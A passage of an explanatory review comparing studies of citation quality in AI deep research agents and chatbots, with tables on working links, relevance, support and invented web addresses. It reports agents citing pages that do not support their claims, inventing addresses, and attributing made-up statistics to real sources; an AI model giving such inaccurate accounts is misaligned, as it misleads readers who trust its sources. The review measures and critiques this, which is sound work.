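| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

These agents are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The scores still show why a developer needs both measures. Gemini's reports had by far the most supported citations, but the figures imply that each report also had roughly 25 unsupported ones, compared with about three in a Perplexity report.

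Neither measure accounts for echoes. The second step removes repeats of a fact only when they cite the same address. In the recall example, Numark's page and the Scottish letter would count as two supported citations, and finding ten more reposts would raise the agent's score further.

### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored links, relevance and support separately. They gave 14 models a web search tool and questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. A program split each report into sentences and matched them to citations, applying a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

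The program then fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page covered the right topic and whether it supported the sentence. Onweller and colleagues call the support score "factual accuracy", but a true sentence fails if the page omits the fact, and a false one passes if the page contains the same error.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Links work | Relevant | Supports the claim |
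|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
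| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but support ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who opened a few links and skimmed the pages would therefore overestimate how well the sources supported the reports. Newer models weren't always better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5.

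The test was strict, since a sentence failed if its fact was missing from the page or the judge was uncertain. The relevance judge was given at most 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the support judge, a figure deep in a company filing would have counted as missing. The scores are lower than those from 2025, but the two studies used different questions, judges and ways of dividing up the text, so the difference doesn't show that agents got worse.

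The number of reports is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 attempts. All 14 rates are consistent with 30 attempts per model.

### Does more searching weaken the citations?

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table gives the share of citations that supported their claims.

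| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Opus 4.6, an average of 42.

The researchers set the limits themselves, which makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between models. It suggests that allowing more calls lowered the support scores of these two models in this setup. The size of the effect is less certain because the paper doesn't give the number of citations at each limit. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations, 11 of them supported, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 92%. Errors in citations from the same report may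 also be correlated, which would widen the interval.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model mixes up facts after reading too many pages. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. An agent with more calls may also write more specific claims, which are harder to support, or put more sentences before each citation. It may reach longer documents, where the judge is more likely to miss the relevant passage. A researcher could test overload directly by having a model write up the same claims with different amounts of other material in its context.

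The share of citations that are supported can fall while the number of supported citations rises. If a short search produced ten citations and 79% passed, the report would have about eight supported citations. If a long search produced 60 and 37% passed, the report would have about 22. The experiment also didn't test whether the reports' conclusions were right, so it doesn't show that an agent that checks more sources reaches worse answers.

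### Addresses that never existed

Some citations fail because the agent invented the web address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) classed an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. If it didn't open but the archive had a copy, they treated the page as real but out of date.

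The researchers checked the web addresses in answers that ten models and agents, most of them from 2024 or 2025, had given to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't open, and the researchers classed between 3% and 13% of all addresses as invented.

The two deep research agents differed greatly in how often they invented web addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models with a search tool. Pooling the results made the agents look worse than the search models, at 10.7% compared with 4.8%, but Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses.

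Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that block automated visitors. However, a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the estimates.

A link checker can remove most broken addresses. Rao and colleagues gave three models such a tool and let them correct their citations before answering. By their count, the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of addresses, though most of those sampled opened in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing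 addresses the checker had already flagged.

Invented addresses were rarer in a later study that used a similar classification. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, classed 1 to 2% of cited addresses as invented. They studied chatbot answers instead of long reports, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Where the support gets lost

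A deep research system often divides its work among several agents. Searchers summarise pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the agent that introduced each error.

Their method compares a sentence that an agent wrote with the material that the agent received. It recognises four kinds of error:

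- The material doesn't support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The material had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- The agent gave some of the necessary citations but not all.

The method traces each unsupported claim in a final report backwards, starting with the agent that wrote the report, until it finds an error. The researchers applied it to three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench.

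| System | Claims that their citations supported | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Most common orchestrator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | Missing or incomplete citations, or uncited material |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | Missing or incomplete citations, or uncited material |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | Content that the material didn't support |

In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and in MS-Agent nearly all did. The system had often found material for a claim, but the reader couldn't trace it. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identifiers of its own internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit, which ran a much smaller model throughout, tended to attribute precise but invented statistics to real sources.

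The orchestrator's share of the errors may be too high, because the method works backward and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher's note was wrong and the orchestrator also dropped its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's sentences separately, AI-Q's researchers made errors in 71% of theirs and its orchestrator in only 31%. Agents that summarised one document at a time had much lower error rates, from 1% to 15%.

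The method is also imperfect. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator original passages instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of supported claims from about 64.5% to 70%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The share of citations that supported their claims rose more clearly with the original passages, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

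Amani and colleagues found a similar gap between what chatbots read and what they cite. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts to models from the same companies. They split the answers into single claims and compared each claim with the pages the search had returned.

The citation right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases, and other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14 to 53% of claims matched a page that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20% matched no page the researchers could find and probably came from the model's memory.

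A match doesn't prove that the model took the claim from that page, because the model may have remembered the fact from training. Still, a language-model judge rated claims with no matching page the least accurate. For ChatGPT, these claims averaged 2.84 on a scale up to 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported and 3.33 for those that matched an uncited page.

How a reader should treat a failed citation depends on why it failed. If the agent read the right page but cited the wrong one, the reader could recover the evidence from the search record. If the claim came from the model's memory, the record has no observation to recover, and the reader has to look for evidence elsewhere.

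### How much do the sources vary?

Two reports from the same agent can cite very different pages. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) ran the same prompt three times in each of the deep research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt asked for research articles on decomposition, a technique for splitting a problem into parts. The figures below come from a 2026 revision of their review.

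| Tool | Average overlap between two runs (Jaccard) | Different papers over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 40 |
| Claude | 23% | 81 |
| Gemini | 9% | 66 |

Two equally long lists with a Jaccard overlap of 31% share about 47% of their references, so about half of ChatGPT's references reappeared between runs. The corresponding figure for Gemini is about 17%. Romanov and Niederer interpret the 31% as meaning that roughly 70% of references changed, which overstates the change.

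The tools also differed in the kinds of publisher they cited. The prompt excluded reviews and non-research articles, and ChatGPT and Claude complied. Gemini cited five to ten blogs, tutorials or similar pages in each of its three runs and invented three references in total. The test used only one prompt, so these differences may not hold for other subjects.

Sharma and Suchdev found an even larger contrast between the two agents that compared Microsoft and Alphabet.

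| | OpenAI agent | Anthropic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per report | 7 | 35 |
| Different sources over 18 reports | 21 | 391 |
| Average overlap between two reports | 44% | 5% |

Nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, received 94% of the OpenAI agent's citations. The Anthropic agent's reports were much more diverse by number of sources. But a filing is the primary source for a company's reported revenue, and a dozen news articles that repeat the figure are not independent sources for it. For a question such as whether Microsoft's management is too optimistic, the filings would be narrow evidence because the company wrote them. Which agent's sources are better therefore depends on the claim. Sharma and Suchdev did not check whether the reports' financial claims were correct.

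On average, two runs of the Anthropic agent with the same prompt shared 41% of their search words, about the same as two runs of the OpenAI agent (43%). Different searches therefore don't explain why the Anthropic agent's sources varied so much.

Amani and colleagues measured the diversity of domains in the search results that chatbots received, not in the citations of reports. In the donated conversations, ten domains accounted for 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were the most common for both but did not appear in Claude's results. The pages that chatbots cited also tended to come from higher-ranked sites than the average search result did. The ranking, Tranco, measures popularity, though the researchers call higher-ranked sites more authoritative.

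Reddit's large share doesn't mean that the results had few origins, since millions of people post there and some report their own experience.

### What combining several reports adds

Romanov and Niederer suggest running the same request several times and merging the references, because each report cites only some of the relevant sources. In their test, three runs found about twice as many papers as one. This helps a literature search because a paper found only in the third run may contain evidence that the other runs missed.

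Runs with different reference lists, like search tools that return different pages, don't necessarily provide independent evidence for a claim. If three reports cite six different pages for the tablets' expiry date, but all six copied it from the regulator's first notice, the date still has only one source. The runs also share a model and usually a search index, so they can make the same mistakes.

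Romanov and Niederer also propose treating the papers that recur most often across runs and tools as a "high confidence set". Only three of the 157 papers appeared in all nine runs. Recurrence is a good sign that a paper exists and that search tools rate it as relevant. But a paper may recur because it is famous or easy to find, so recurrence isn't a reason to believe its findings.

### From the claim to a reliable origin

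To judge a cited claim fully, an evaluator would have to check whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, where the page got its information, and whether that original source was right. The table compares how far six evaluations go through these checks. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier, a judge model labels the first check that an answer fails.

| Evaluation | Page exists | Page supports the claim | Separate origins | Claim is true |
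|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Du and colleagues | Only through the support test | Yes | No | No |
| Onweller and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | A language model scores it |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it checks how answers weigh conflicting sources |

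None of the six covers the whole chain. Zhao and colleagues come closest because they check both whether sources have separate origins and how authoritative conflicting sources are, but they can't always confirm where a page's information came from.

Expert scoring could cover more of the chain of sources behind a report. DRACO, a 2026 benchmark that Romanov and Niederer mention, scores reports in ten fields against about 40 expert-written criteria per task, including factual accuracy and citation quality. A report can score well on both while relying on a single original source, unless the criteria also cover where the cited pages got their information.

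Outside evaluators also need a record of what the agent did. Hirsch and colleagues could trace errors because their three systems were open and logged every step. Such records are often missing for related systems that run experiments as well as search. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of these systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues describe some of their rates as only a rough guide, because a second coder often disagreed on the categories that required more interpretation.

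Before the correction, an evaluator could not have determined the tablets' expiry date even with a complete log, because they could only have traced the date back to the regulator's notice.
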